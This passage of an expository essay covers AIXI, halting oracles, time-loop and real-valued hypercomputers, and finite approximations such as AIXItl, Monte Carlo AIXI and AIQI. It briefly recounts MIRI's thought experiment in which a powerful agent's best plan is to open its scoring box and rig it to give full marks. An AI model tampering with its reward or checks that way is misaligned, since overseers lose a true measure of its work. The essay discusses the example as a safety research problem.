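Memory is a separate problem. Under the Bekenstein bound, which Borsten and Kim treat as the counterpart of their limit on time, a region of finite size and energy has only finitely many distinguishable states. A computer confined to such a region must eventually stop or repeat itself, even with unlimited time, so it would have to keep growing to test every program.

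### Sending the answer back in time

A *closed timelike curve* is a path through spacetime that leads back to its own past. If such loops existed, they could lead to paradoxes, such as a computer that receives one bit from its future self and sends back the opposite bit. We therefore can't simply assume that a computer could run a long computation and send the answer back to the start.

In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that probabilities must be the same before and after a trip around the loop, which avoids contradictions. The bit that gets flipped is then 0 or 1 with probability ½ each, because flipping it leaves these probabilities unchanged. *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, 2016) shows how to use this rule to decide whether a program stops.

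The computer receives a string from the future that is supposed to record the program's first few steps. It checks the string and does one of three things:

- If the record is correct and shows the program stopping, the computer sends it back unchanged.
- If the record is correct but the program is still running, the computer adds one step with probability ½, and otherwise sends back an empty record.
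- If the string is not a correct record, the computer sends back an empty record.

If the program stops at step 3, any probability on shorter records gradually moves to the complete record and never returns, so only the complete record is consistent. If the program never stops, the only consistent probabilities are ½ for the empty record, ¼ for one step, ⅛ for two steps, and so on. A single record is therefore enough to tell whether the program stops. If the record shows the program still running, the program will never stop, even though such a record contains only one step on average.

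Aaronson and colleagues proved that these machines can solve exactly the same problems as an ordinary computer with a halting oracle, and that quantum versions can solve no more. One such machine could therefore compute ε-optimal AIXI with either a finite lifetime or the recursive definition of value.

This method requires a time loop, Deutsch's rule, and room for records of any length, since a program that stops may run for a very long time first. If the loop can carry only strings whose length is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of the input, the machine solves only problems that an ordinary computer could solve given enough time. The consistent history that occurs might also be one that defeats the computation, such as one in which the computer never switches on. Under a rival model of time travel, with a suitable finiteness condition, the loop gives no uncomputable answers. Creating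 a loop also seems to require exotic conditions such as negative energy density. Aaronson and colleagues do not object if readers take their result as evidence against time loops.

### Infinitely precise numbers

The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann studied neural networks whose connection strengths, or weights, can be any real number. If the weights are fractions, these networks can compute only what a Turing machine can. With arbitrary real weights and enough time, they can compute the answer to every yes-or-no question about strings of bits, including all halting questions.

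A neural network could determine whether any program stops by storing the answers in one of its weights. If all programs are numbered, there is a weight whose nth binary digit is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it doesn't. A network that can extract these digits can look up any answer. But to give the answer for program 1,000, the weight would have to be accurate to about 300 decimal places, and the slightest noise would erase the digits needed. Somebody would also have to find the right weight, which no computer can calculate.

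The logician Martin Davis objected that this gets uncomputable answers out only by putting them in. *In Memory of Martin Davis* (2024) records his related point that no scientific observation could give us a real number to full precision. In *Precision and Turing-computability*, an online exchange from 2002, a defender of these networks replied that the interesting result is what they can do in limited time, and did not claim anyone could build one.

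Davis's objection rules out real-valued weights as a way to build a hypercomputer, and it applies to any oracle whose answers someone would have to supply. It doesn't apply to accelerating machines, black hole computers or time loops, which start from an ordinary finite program but depend on an extraordinary physical process. The case against those has to come from physics.

Copeland and Shagrir discuss another possible exception. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the standard equation for waves in three dimensions can turn computable starting conditions into uncomputable behaviour. Nobody knows whether those conditions are physically possible.

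### The physical Church–Turing thesis

The philosopher Jack Copeland, who helped coin the word "hypercomputer" in 1999, has long argued that the Church–Turing thesis doesn't rule out hypercomputers, and that the many people who think it does have misread it. In the 1930s, a "computer" was a person who calculated by following rules. Alonzo Church and Turing claimed that a Turing machine can do anything such a person could do with unlimited time and paper. That claim could be true even if some physical device did more.

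Copeland and Shagrir distinguish three claims about the physical world. The modest claim is that a Turing machine could compute every function that a physical computing system computes. The bold claim is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The "super-bold" claim is that a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of every physical system's behaviour. A working hypercomputer would refute all three, but the super-bold claim could fail without one. For example, a physical process that produced random digits forever would almost certainly generate an uncomputable sequence, but we could not use that sequence to work out which programs stop.

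In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a quantum material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. They did this by encoding the halting problem in the interactions between the material's atoms. Making the material and measuring it wouldn't let us solve the halting problem, because a sample can change from having no gap to having one at an arbitrarily large size, and no program can calculate that size in general. We therefore learn no more from measuring a small sample than from running the encoded program for a limited time. The material is also highly artificial.

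Copeland and Shagrir conclude that there is "not a shred of evidence" that even the super-bold claim is false in the actual universe, but that it would be premature to call it true. This is more cautious than the slogan, criticised by Davis, in which Copeland announced a search for a practicable way to build an oracle.

Toby Ord, who surveyed the subject, saw no more reason to reject hypercomputation than there had been to reject curved space before Einstein. Davis (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, answered that Turing's model covers every device we can build under the known laws of physics, so the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims a device could do more. He did not rule hypercomputers out, but he thought one would require an astounding discovery, and he gave the black hole proposal as an example. Davis seems right about the burden of proof. Curved space was also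 only a mathematical possibility until observations supported it, and no observation yet supports a hypercomputer.

Some recent arguments claim more than this. *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability* (2025) argues that designers of physical oracles commit an "oracle fallacy", because any physical system is limited by its own computability. That assumes physical systems are computable, which is the point in dispute. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) is right that nobody has shown any proposed hypercomputer to be physically realisable, but it gives the Church–Turing thesis as the reason. The original thesis is about human calculation, so it can't establish limits on physical machines. The physical arguments of Borsten and Kim are more informative, because they identify what would go wrong in particular designs.

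### Testing a supposed halting oracle

If someone gave us a box and claimed it was a halting oracle, we could check some of its answers by running the programs, but no run could confirm that a program never stops.

Davis raised a more general difficulty in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*. He imagined engineers unveiling a machine that supposedly outputs an uncomputable sequence of numbers. However long we watch, we see only finitely many of them, and every finite sequence is also the beginning of some computable one. An ordinary computer that ran each program for 10³⁰ steps and then classified those still running as endless would pass every test we could complete in fewer steps, and so would one with a long enough table of correct answers.

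We could make the tests harder by choosing programs that mathematicians have proved will never stop, or whose behaviour depends on a difficult theorem. Correct answers would be strong evidence that the box contained something remarkable, but they could never show that it would answer correctly for every program.

The same is true of ordinary machines. No finite number of sums proves that a calculator would add every pair of numbers correctly if it had enough memory. We trust it because we understand how it works and have good evidence for the physics behind it. We would need similar grounds to trust a halting oracle, but they would be harder to get because the physics would have to hold exactly over infinitely many steps or to infinite precision.

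Ord replied that our inability to verify a hypercomputer doesn't show that none exists. Davis agreed, but thought that being unable to verify one "certainly counts against its possible usefulness". Whether it does depends on how the machine is used. A mathematician who needs certainty could not rely on an unexplained machine, but someone who used it to choose actions could still judge it by how well those actions turned out.

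## How a hypercomputer would turn AIXI into a working superhuman agent

A halting oracle can only tell us whether a given program ever stops, but we can rephrase many other questions in those terms. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first number that isn't such a sum. If the oracle answers that the program never stops, the conjecture is true. Otherwise it is false, and running the program will find the exception.

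One query is enough because one exception would refute the conjecture. One query may not settle the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. If we ask the oracle whether there is a pair above a million, or above any other number, a yes leaves the conjecture open. In its usual form, the conjecture is a Π₂ question, and answering every Π₂ question takes a second-level oracle.

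An ordinary halting oracle might still settle it by finding a proof. A program can go through all possible texts, check whether each is a valid proof from some agreed axioms, and stop if it finds one, so we can learn whether a proof exists with a single query. To get the proof itself, we ask whether there is one of at most 1 bit, 2 bits, 4 bits and so on, then narrow down the length of the shortest. Next we ask whether a proof of this length begins with a 0, and continue bit by bit. A proof of a million bits takes about 40 queries for the length and a million for the text. Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof from the usual axioms. If Goldbach's conjecture were one of them, the search for a proof would find nothing, but the direct query would still give the answer.

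The same method finds the shortest program that prints a given file. We ask whether any program of at most n bits prints the file and stops, find the smallest n for which the answer is yes, and then work out the program one bit at a time. For a million-bit file, this takes at most about a million queries, whereas an exhaustive search would have around 2^1,000,000 candidates to try. Given a century of planetary positions, the method would probably produce something equivalent to the law of gravity, together with a list of the measurement errors.

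### Choosing an action with halting queries

AIXI weighs all the programs that fit its history, not just the shortest, and it has to plan as well as predict. A halting oracle can still do nearly all the computation this requires. Leike and Hutter don't count the queries needed, so the numbers below are an unpublished calculation from their lemma.

For an agent with a finite lifetime and rewards scaled so that the value of an action lies between 0 and 1, the value of action a after history h is the fraction N(a)/ξ(h). The denominator is the probability that the universal mixture assigns to the percepts so far. The numerator is what the AIXI equation gives for action a before dividing by that probability. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimates of the numerator and denominator can rise but never fall, so its estimate of the fraction can rise or fall. But ξ(h) is the same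 for every action, so the agent can compare actions by their numerators alone.

To find out whether N(a) is greater than some number q, we write a program that starts with k = 1 and does the following:

1. Run every candidate program of up to k bits for k steps, on every possible sequence of actions up to the end of the agent's life.
2. For each possible continuation of the history, add up the weights of the programs that have reproduced the history and the continuation so far.
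3. Estimate N(a) from these weights, using the alternating maxima and sums of the AIXI equation.
4. Stop if the estimate is above q. Otherwise, increase k by one and start again.

The estimate never falls and converges to N(a), so the program stops if and only if N(a) is greater than q. We don't have to run the program, only give its text to the oracle, and one answer covers infinitely many candidate programs and the whole tree of possible futures.

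We can then narrow down the number by repeated halving. If it is 0.3, three queries show that it isn't above ½, is above ¼, and isn't above ⅜, which places it between 0.25 and 0.375.

Suppose the agent has four possible actions and must choose one whose value is within 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, of the best. Suppose also that ξ(h) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, roughly what the mixture would assign to a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses. An error of 2⁻²⁰ in the value then corresponds to an error of 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ in N(a). Each query halves the range in which N(a) can lie, so 1,020 queries are enough for one action and 4,080 for all four. The agent then takes the action whose range is highest.

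Most of those queries only establish that N(a) begins with about a thousand zeros. Finding the size of ξ(h) first is quicker. Asking whether it is above 2⁻¹, 2⁻², 2⁻⁴ and so on, and then narrowing down the exponent, takes 20 queries. N(a) can't be larger than ξ(h), so 21 more queries per action give the required precision, for a total of 104. On the accelerating machine from the previous section, which needs two seconds per query, choosing an action would take three and a half minutes instead of more than two hours. The number of queries also grows very slowly with experience. If ξ(h) were 2^(−1,000,000,000), the total would still be under 150.

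The agent can keep its total loss over a lifetime of a million steps below about a millionth by working to a precision of 2⁻⁴⁰, which takes another 80 queries per step. With the recursive definition of value and a computable discount, nearly the same program works for an agent with an infinite lifetime.

Given the answers to halting questions, a short brute-force algorithm can compute AIXI. *Dreams of AIXI*, an online essay, says that an "infinite or near-infinite Turing Machine" would allow a relatively simple brute-force algorithm for universal intelligence. This is right about the computation only if the machine also has those answers, since an ordinary Turing machine already has an infinite tape and cannot compute AIXI.

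### The argument that the agent would be superhuman

Yudkowsky (2015) wrote that, to a first approximation, AIXI could solve every ordinary problem that a human being or an intergalactic civilisation could, and that it "could tear apart a god like tinfoil". Leike and Hutter more cautiously call AIXI a proposed answer to the question of how to solve AI with infinite computation.

In Yudkowsky's *Solomonoff induction: Intro Dialogue*, an enthusiast makes the case for superhuman prediction to a sceptical computer scientist. The enthusiast points out that a list of all computer programs includes an exact simulation of the mathematician Terence Tao. Whenever the simulation predicts better than the programs that have the most weight in the mixture, its share of the weight grows. The mixture can therefore do only a limited amount worse than Tao in total, even if nobody understands how he thinks.

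Sterkenburg gives the theorem behind this. It extends the reasoning for Solomonoff's error bound from the true source to every predictor in the mixture. On any sequence, the mixture's total surprise, measured in bits, exceeds that of an n-bit program by at most n. Each time the mixture gives half as much probability as the program to what happens next, this excess grows by one bit.

That only shows that the mixture would not be much worse than Tao. The argument extends to superhuman predictors because the universal prior penalises a program for its length but not for its running time or memory. A program that simulates a million copies of Tao, conferring for a thousand years before each prediction, is only slightly longer than a program that simulates one, so the mixture's total disadvantage against the group is only slightly larger too.

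The size of these limits determines how long the predictor could keep falling behind. The dialogue supposes that describing an adult brain takes a petabyte, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits. It also mentions an estimate that early visual processing reduces what we see to about a megabit per second. At that rate, a predictor that lost a full bit to Tao on every bit it received would take about 250 years to reach the limit. But a newborn's brain, which learns the rest from experience, might need only 75 megabytes of wiring instructions. The predictor would reach that smaller limit in ten minutes, and afterwards it could fall no further behind a program that learns as a child does from the same data.

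Yudkowsky expects the true figures to be far smaller, because a short program could specify a universe with simple physics in which a vast civilisation arises and makes predictions. This is unproven, and the enthusiast in the dialogue admits that it isn't obvious how to get good predictions out of such a civilisation.

So the argument works for prediction if human reasoning is computable. It doesn't carry over directly to action, because AIXI's mixture contains environments, not policies. A simulation of Tao in the list helps AIXI predict what will happen, but no theorem limits how much less reward AIXI can collect than Tao would in the same situation. AIXI does at least as well as Tao on average over the whole mixture, but it may still do worse than him in our world.

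AIXI's true expected reward gets close to the best achievable if experience identifies the world well enough. Suppose the true environment holds 99% of the weight. The other environments together can then add at most 0.01 to the expected value of any policy. From that point on, AIXI's true expected reward is therefore within 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, of the best that any policy could achieve, so no human or civilisation could beat it by more than that. Whether the true environment ever reaches 99% depends on what the agent observes.

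The argument also needs the agent's world to be computable, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the agent has a hypercomputer. If physics allowed one halting oracle, it might allow others. A rival with its own oracle could always produce the bit to which our predictor gives the lower probability, as Putnam's program does against a computable predictor, and no program in the mixture would describe the rival correctly. The claim of superhuman performance is safest if the agent has the only hypercomputer and the rest of the world is computable.

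### What computing power does not supply

An oracle can extract everything the data imply, but it can't add to the data. Suppose someone has encrypted a long English message with a 128-bit key. Only one key is likely to turn the text back into English, so about 128 queries to the oracle would find it. But if the key is a random string as long as the message and is used only once, every message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so no amount of computing power can reveal which one was sent.

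Learning about the world has the same limit. If the program for the true environment is 1,000 bits longer than a rival, it starts with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the rival's weight. Each observation to which it assigns twice the rival's probability doubles its relative weight. After 1,000 such observations the two have equal weight, and after seven more the true environment has over 99% of their combined weight. If the observations don't distinguish between them, no amount of computation will change the ratio.

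It is less clear how much experience an agent would need if it wasted none of it, and people may easily overestimate the amount. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the sceptic objects that learning can be much faster when the learner chooses what to look at. The enthusiast replies that we should imagine an advanced civilisation studying the record of somebody's life for years, and that this person had already directed their eyes towards useful things. That is a good reply when the record contains the answer, but the agent would have to investigate for itself any question that nobody in the record had investigated.

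AIXI would need suitable sensors to become a working superhuman agent. In Legg's game with two fair coins, AIXI would earn the same 50 cents a round as any sensible player if it couldn't see the toss. With a fast camera filming the coins as they left the hand, it could earn considerably more, because the player calls before the coins settle. The actions available to the agent matter too, though having only a few is less of a restriction than it seems. With only two actions, an agent could still spell out any message in binary, and its influence would then depend on how fast it could write and whether anyone acted on what they read.

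Time is another limit. AIXI's formalism counts steps, and the environment waits for as long as the agent takes to choose. An agent driving in real traffic couldn't take three and a half minutes to choose an action. A hypercomputer near a black hole would be even less useful, because the traveller who receives the answers can't come back out to act on them. Even with instant answers, a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. An oracle could replace experiments whose results follow from physical laws and conditions we already know, such as how a given protein folds, but not those that measure something unknown.

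Extra computing power doesn't correct the agent's beliefs about actions it never tries, either. AIXI's predictions are guaranteed to converge only for the policy it follows, and a dogmatic prior can make it do nothing forever. An oracle lets the agent work out exactly what its prior implies, but an agent with such a prior would still do nothing. It could have all the sensors, time and data it needed and never use them. This is the most serious gap in the argument, because it concerns the agent's competence and not just its circumstances.

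Finally, someone has to supply a reward worth maximising. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the safety of smarter-than-human AI, explains the difficulty in *MIRI's Approach* with an imaginary box that displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. We know how to write a brute-force program, essentially a bounded version of AIXI, that would become very good at answering. But MIRI specifies that the box must be indestructible, because otherwise the highest-scoring plan is very likely to be to open the box and alter it to always give full marks. Computing power makes the agent better at finding such plans, but it doesn't help us state a goal that no score captures.

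### Poe, Shannon and unbounded analysis

Nobody expects to run AIXI on a halting oracle, but according to Arbital, researchers use hypothetical oracles in thought experiments about single programs and to set up exact relations between imaginary agents. For instance, an agent with a stronger oracle than another can predict the other directly.

Poe thought that no machine could play chess because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no move in chess follows necessarily from the position on the board. He correctly noticed that the number of possible moves and replies makes chess hard. But he missed that a machine doesn't need the next move to follow from the position, because it can examine every move in turn by steps that are each completely determined.

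Shannon's search tree removed that confusion, though it was useless as a program. He estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible chess games. In *Unphysically large finite computer*, Yudkowsky guesses that a clever civilisation might get 10¹⁰⁰ computations out of our universe, which is far too few for even one per game. He treats finite computations too large for our universe as equivalent to hypercomputation for practical purposes. But he notes that reducing an infinite problem to a finite one can still be an advance, because infinite cases have their own mathematical pitfalls.

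Thinking about the full tree made it easier to find and judge the methods that eventually worked. One method searches only a few moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is, for example by counting pieces. The estimate replaces the unsearched part of the tree. Another method, alpha-beta pruning, skips branches that can't affect the choice. If one reply refutes a move, the program doesn't need to examine the other replies. The program still finds the same move, and in the best case it searches only about the square root of the original number of positions.

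MIRI divides the open problems in AI into those we could solve by brute force but can't yet solve in practice, and those we couldn't solve even by brute force. It puts reinforcement learning in the first group, largely because of Hutter and Legg's work. According to MIRI, the founders of DeepMind named the completion of Legg's thesis as one of four signs that it was time to start working on artificial general intelligence. Legg was one of those founders, so this is evidence that the theory encouraged people to begin, but not that they used it to decide what to build.

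Nobody can test AIXI by experiment, because nobody can run it. The sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue objects that any crank could claim his program would be intelligent on a large enough computer. A proof can answer this objection, and one exists for prediction. The proofs that AIXI acts well are weaker or depend on the choice of universal machine, so the objection is stronger for action.

Assuming unlimited computing power can also remove the interesting part of a problem. For example, the difficulty in having an agent safely approve a new version of itself is to explain how it could trust a successor at least as capable as itself. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate the new version exactly and look at the result, but this avoids the difficulty because it works only if the agent is larger than its successor.

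### Whether efficiency is the substance of intelligence

If a short program with an oracle would be superhuman, one might conclude that intelligence is only a matter of efficiency. On this view, Solomonoff and Hutter have worked out what an intelligent agent should do, and the remaining problem is how to do it in fewer computational steps.

The objection is that solving a problem in fewer steps is what we mean by intelligence. Sorting 50 numbers is a much simpler example. One method is to try every arrangement until one is correct, but there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ of them. Another is to sort small groups and merge them, which takes fewer than 300 comparisons. Someone who knew only the first method would understand exactly what sorting is but would still have nearly everything to learn about how to do it. An oracle makes the two methods equally good, which hides the important difference between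 them, the number of steps.

The query procedure for AIXI shows the same thing on a larger scale. It contains no concepts, memories or analogies, and no way of telling a promising idea from a hopeless one. People need these because they can't try everything. A hypercomputer could therefore be described as making intelligence unnecessary just as accurately as making it easy.

Yudkowsky comes close to conceding this in his dialogue. The sceptic suggests that the good reasoning is in the programs that Solomonoff's method promotes, not in the method itself. She compares this to natural selection, which produced human beings even though population genetics doesn't explain how intelligence works. The enthusiast agrees that the method may lead to good reasoning without being a full account of it. He still thinks the method itself contains a lot of good reasoning, such as the rule that simplicity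 and fit with the evidence can be measured in the same units.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "intelligence". Under the Legg–Hutter definition, an agent's intelligence depends on the reward it collects, however much computation it uses, so the agent with the oracle is highly intelligent. Someone who cares about how a mind copes with limited resources will want a different definition, but the oracle could do the same things under either one.

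The comparison with chess is weaker evidence than it seems that knowing an unbounded solution helps people find an efficient one. Shannon described his practical methods in the same paper as the full search tree, and they were recognisably versions of it that needed less computation. But the enthusiast in the dialogue admits that Solomonoff's method "isn't easily approximated the way that chess is". A chess program usually plays better if it looks one move further ahead, whereas running a million more candidate programs may not improve an approximation of AIXI at all.

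## What finite computers can approximate

AIXI has no shortcut as natural as the one in chess, so researchers have approximated it in very different ways, from brute-force search with a time limit to neural networks trained on the output of random programs.

### AIXItl

Hutter designed a computable agent, AIXItl, that considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per action.

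Hutter's first attempt kept AIXI's equation but limited the mixture to environments that a program of at most l bits can compute within t steps. That agent is computable, but it still searches the whole tree of possible futures. It would play chess as well as any program that does a full search in time t, but would take about 2^l times as long. Hutter dismissed it as useless in practice, because full-search programs play chess very badly in any reasonable time.

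AIXItl therefore searches through policies, not environments. At every step, each candidate program outputs an action together with an estimate of the reward it would go on to collect, and AIXItl takes the action that comes with the highest estimate. This would fail if a bad program could simply output a huge number. Hutter therefore admits only programs with a proof that their estimate never exceeds their true expected reward under the universal mixture ξ. The agent works as follows:

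1. Go through every string of a fixed length and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its reward.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program for up to t steps. If it hasn't finished by then, set its estimate to 0.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and return to the third step.

Although the expected reward under ξ is uncomputable, a computer can approximate it from below if we leave out the division that turns weights into probabilities. A program that runs this approximation for a fixed number of steps and outputs the result so far can't overestimate, and we can prove this from how the program works. With enough steps, the estimates of such programs come as close as we like to the best possible value.

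Hutter proved that after every history, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the limits on length, time and proof size. He calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than all of them. But the theorem compares estimates, not the rewards the programs would collect. Suppose program A has an estimate of 0.6 and a true value of 0.65, while program B has an estimate of 0.5 and a true value of 0.9. AIXItl follows A. Hutter doubts that a sophisticated policy could find good actions without some kind of justification for them, but he accepts that it may be impossible to turn the justification into a provable estimate in reasonable time. A large neural network would probably do badly by this measure however well it acted, because nobody knows how to prove much about the reward it would collect.

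AIXItl can also switch programs at every step, so a program may have to continue from a situation another program created. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game. He thinks it does little harm when a task divides into separate episodes, since the agent can switch programs between them.

### What AIXItl costs

AIXItl takes on the order of t × 2^l steps per action. For l = 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, there are about 10³⁰¹ programs. Yudkowsky guesses that a clever civilisation might get 10¹⁰⁰ computations out of our universe. That would be enough to run a single step of one in every 10²⁰¹ of these programs.

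Suppose instead that a machine performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, each program gets a million steps, and the agent has one second per action. The machine can then run 10¹² programs per action, which makes l about 40 bits, or five characters. The C program that prints 1 forever, Legg's example of a very simple program, takes 224 bits. A machine ten times as fast would add only 3.3 bits to l. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, counting better hardware, larger investments and more efficient algorithms. Even if all of that growth helped AIXItl, l would take about 55 years to grow from 40 bits to 224.

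The search for proofs takes even more computation. A proof about a program is typically much longer than the program, and the agent has to check every string of the chosen length before its first action. At 10,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ such strings. Hutter notes that for any reasonable lifetime, this initial search takes far more computation than all the actions that follow.

The theorem compares AIXItl only with programs that use t steps per action, while AIXItl uses about 2^l times as many. A different program with as much computing time as AIXItl could therefore be far better. Hutter would have preferred an agent that matches the best of its competitors within the same time limit, but he thinks such an agent may not exist.

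Hutter uses RSA, an encryption method whose public key is the product of two large primes, to show that a problem can require little data but a lot of computation. The function that decrypts a message using only the public key has a short description, since it only has to find the two primes and apply a simple rule, so AIXI would need very little data to learn it. But all known ways to compute it on an ordinary computer are extremely slow, and Hutter says no practical set-up time would let AIXItl find the primes.

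### A prior that penalises slow programs

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *speed prior*, which gives less weight to programs that are long or slow. In a simple version, a program of n bits that takes T steps to print the data gets weight 2⁻ⁿ/T. Doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program.

This makes the total weight computable. The programs that need more than T steps have a combined weight of less than 1/T, so a computer that runs all programs for T steps misses less than 1/T. It can finish because a program can read at most T bits in T steps, which leaves only finitely many cases to try. An approximation of AIXI with the usual prior never comes with this guarantee.

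However, this assurance takes a lot of computation. After 1,000 bits that look like coin tosses, the programs that fit the data have a combined weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less. To be sure that the missing weight is smaller than that, the computer has to run programs for more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹ again. Genewein and colleagues say that such versions of AIXI are computable but still impractical.

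The penalty for slowness also changes the agent's beliefs less than one might expect. The previous section compared a simulation of one Terence Tao with a simulation of a million copies who confer for a thousand years before each prediction. If the single Tao thinks for one second before each prediction, the group takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ times as long to simulate, but this adds only 55 bits to its penalty. The speed prior therefore hardly weakens the argument that the mixture contains superhuman predictors, though running them is still difficult.

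*From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines a computable form of induction over programs with bounded resources and shows that a weaker version of Solomonoff's error bound still holds for it. This induction's predictions also depend fairly little on the choice of universal machine.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that runs on ordinary computers. Kim and Lee, who tested it against their own agent, explain that it replaces AIXI's mixture of all programs with context-tree weighting, and AIXI's full search with a sampled one.

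Context-tree weighting predicts the next bit from the bits just before it. The simplest model only counts how often 0s and 1s have come up. A more complex one keeps separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. Either case can be split again according to the bit before that, and so on up to a fixed depth. Each way of splitting gives a tree, and the method averages the predictions of all the trees, with less weight on those that have more splits.

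There are 458,330 trees with a maximum depth of 5, and with a maximum depth of 32, which Kim and Lee used for one game, the number of trees has about 760 million digits. But the trees share branches, so the method can calculate the exact average by updating just 33 pairs of counts for each new bit.

Context-tree weighting keeps AIXI's averaging and its preference for simple explanations, but for a far smaller class of hypotheses. A short program can print the digits of π, but as far as anyone knows the last few digits don't help predict the next one, so context-tree weighting would do no better than chance. It also can't use anything that happened further back than its maximum depth.

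The second replacement is Monte Carlo tree search. The agent samples some possible futures from its model instead of examining them all, and it takes more samples for the actions that have done well so far. In one test, the agent searches a grid of 16 squares for a goal. It has four moves and looks 12 steps ahead, so there are about 17 million possible sequences of moves, not counting the percepts. Kim and Lee let it sample 40 futures for each decision.

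Another test is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. An agent that notices this can answer the repeated rock with paper and win for certain. It can do better by also playing scissors whenever the opponent is about to play at random. Scissors is no worse than any other choice for that round, and a third of the time it loses to rock, which makes the next round a certain win. This strategy wins half of all rounds, loses a quarter and draws a quarter. To find it, the agent needs a model of the opponent and a plan that looks at least one round beyond the current one.

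The third test is Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which players can bluff. Kim and Lee report that MC-AIXI-CTW can play these games optimally, but only with orders of magnitude more computation than they gave it. MC-AIXI-CTW is a working agent based on AIXI, and it learns several games without anyone programming their rules. The games are still tiny, though, and the number of samples an agent needs grows quickly as it has to look further ahead.

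### Predicting rewards instead of planning

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues published Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI without the planning. It learns models of its environment and its own behaviour. For each possible action, it estimates the reward it would get if it then behaved as its self-model predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose that pressing left twice gives a reward of 1, pressing left and then right gives 0, and pressing right first gives 0.4. If the self-model predicts that the second press is equally likely to be left or right, pressing left first has an estimated value of 0.5, so the agent presses left. A second left is then worth 1, so it presses left again. As the self-model learns to predict the second left, the estimated value of the first left rises towards 1. The self-model thus accounts for what the agent has learned to do later, without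 the agent searching a tree of its own future choices.

In the same example, the agent can go wrong if its self-model starts by giving a second left a probability of only 0.3. Pressing left first then looks worse than the certain 0.4, so the agent presses right and never finds out how it would have behaved after pressing left. According to Kim and Lee, the original proof that Self-AIXI eventually acts well depended on unjustified assumptions. They prove that if the agent occasionally acts at random, it eventually comes within ε of the best possible value, where ε depends on how often it does so.

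The agent AIQI drops AIXI's model of the environment and predicts only the reward that will follow each action. Most practical reinforcement learning also works without an explicit model.

AIQI has four settings: how often it acts at random, how far ahead it adds up rewards, how finely it divides the possible totals, and how many predictors it uses. It needs several predictors because the total reward that follows an action isn't known until many steps later. The predictors take turns, and each learns from totals that are already complete.

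For any ε, Kim and Lee's theorem gives sufficient values for these settings. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent may act at random at most once in 10,000 steps. It adds up the rewards of 917 steps, sorts the totals into at least 10,000 levels, and uses at least 1,307 predictors. With probability one, its expected reward then eventually comes within 0.1 (plus an arbitrarily small margin) of the best possible from the same point and stays there. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes.

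No deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can give such a guarantee for every computable environment if ε is below ¼. AIQI can because it never stops taking random actions. Those actions also endanger the agent in the way Cohen and colleagues described. If there are two actions and one is always fatal, an agent with these settings would take the fatal one at random after about 20,000 steps on average, if it had not already chosen it deliberately.

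The theorem's main condition is a *grain of truth*, meaning that each predictor must give positive weight to the correct probabilities for the rewards that follow AIQI's actions. Those rewards also depend on AIQI's later actions, which depend on its predictors, so the predictors must include a correct description of the results of their own use. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a *reflective oracle*, an imagined device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The guarantee therefore covers an idealised agent, not the program they ran.

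That program, AIQI-CTW, uses context-tree weighting to predict the rewards. In eight runs of each of the three games, it did better than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time because it makes each decision much faster. Its runs lasted 100,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for MC-AIXI-CTW, so the result shows that it saves computation, not that it learns from less experience.

An agent that learns by watching another player can learn less if it has no model. Kim and Lee construct a game in which taking action 1 at every step of an episode earns a reward of 1. Starting with action 1 and then deviating earns 0, and starting with any other action earns a guaranteed smaller reward, say 0.3. Suppose AIQI learns from the record of a player who completes the winning sequence only 15% of the time after starting it. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 is worth 0.15, so it avoids that action. AIXI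 would do better with the same record, because Hutter proved that if any policy can learn to act optimally from a given source of experience, AIXI does too. AIXI has a model, so it can work out the value of a sequence that the other player rarely completed.

### Training a network on random programs

All these agents need a good predictor, and context-tree weighting is a weak substitute for Solomonoff's. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues explored whether neural networks could learn to make Solomonoff's predictions from examples. They trained the networks on patterns generated by universal Turing machines.

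Suppose we feed random bits to a universal machine many times and record what it prints. Among the outputs that begin with x, the share that continue with a 1 is Solomonoff's probability for a 1. In the earlier example with three hypotheses, an average of 1,024.5 out of every 1,026 outputs that begin with eight 1s would continue with another. A network that gives the next 1 a probability q has an average surprise of

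−0.9985 × ln q − 0.0015 × ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q is 0.9985. Training the network to reduce its surprise therefore moves its predictions towards Solomonoff's, although nobody has calculated the sum over programs.

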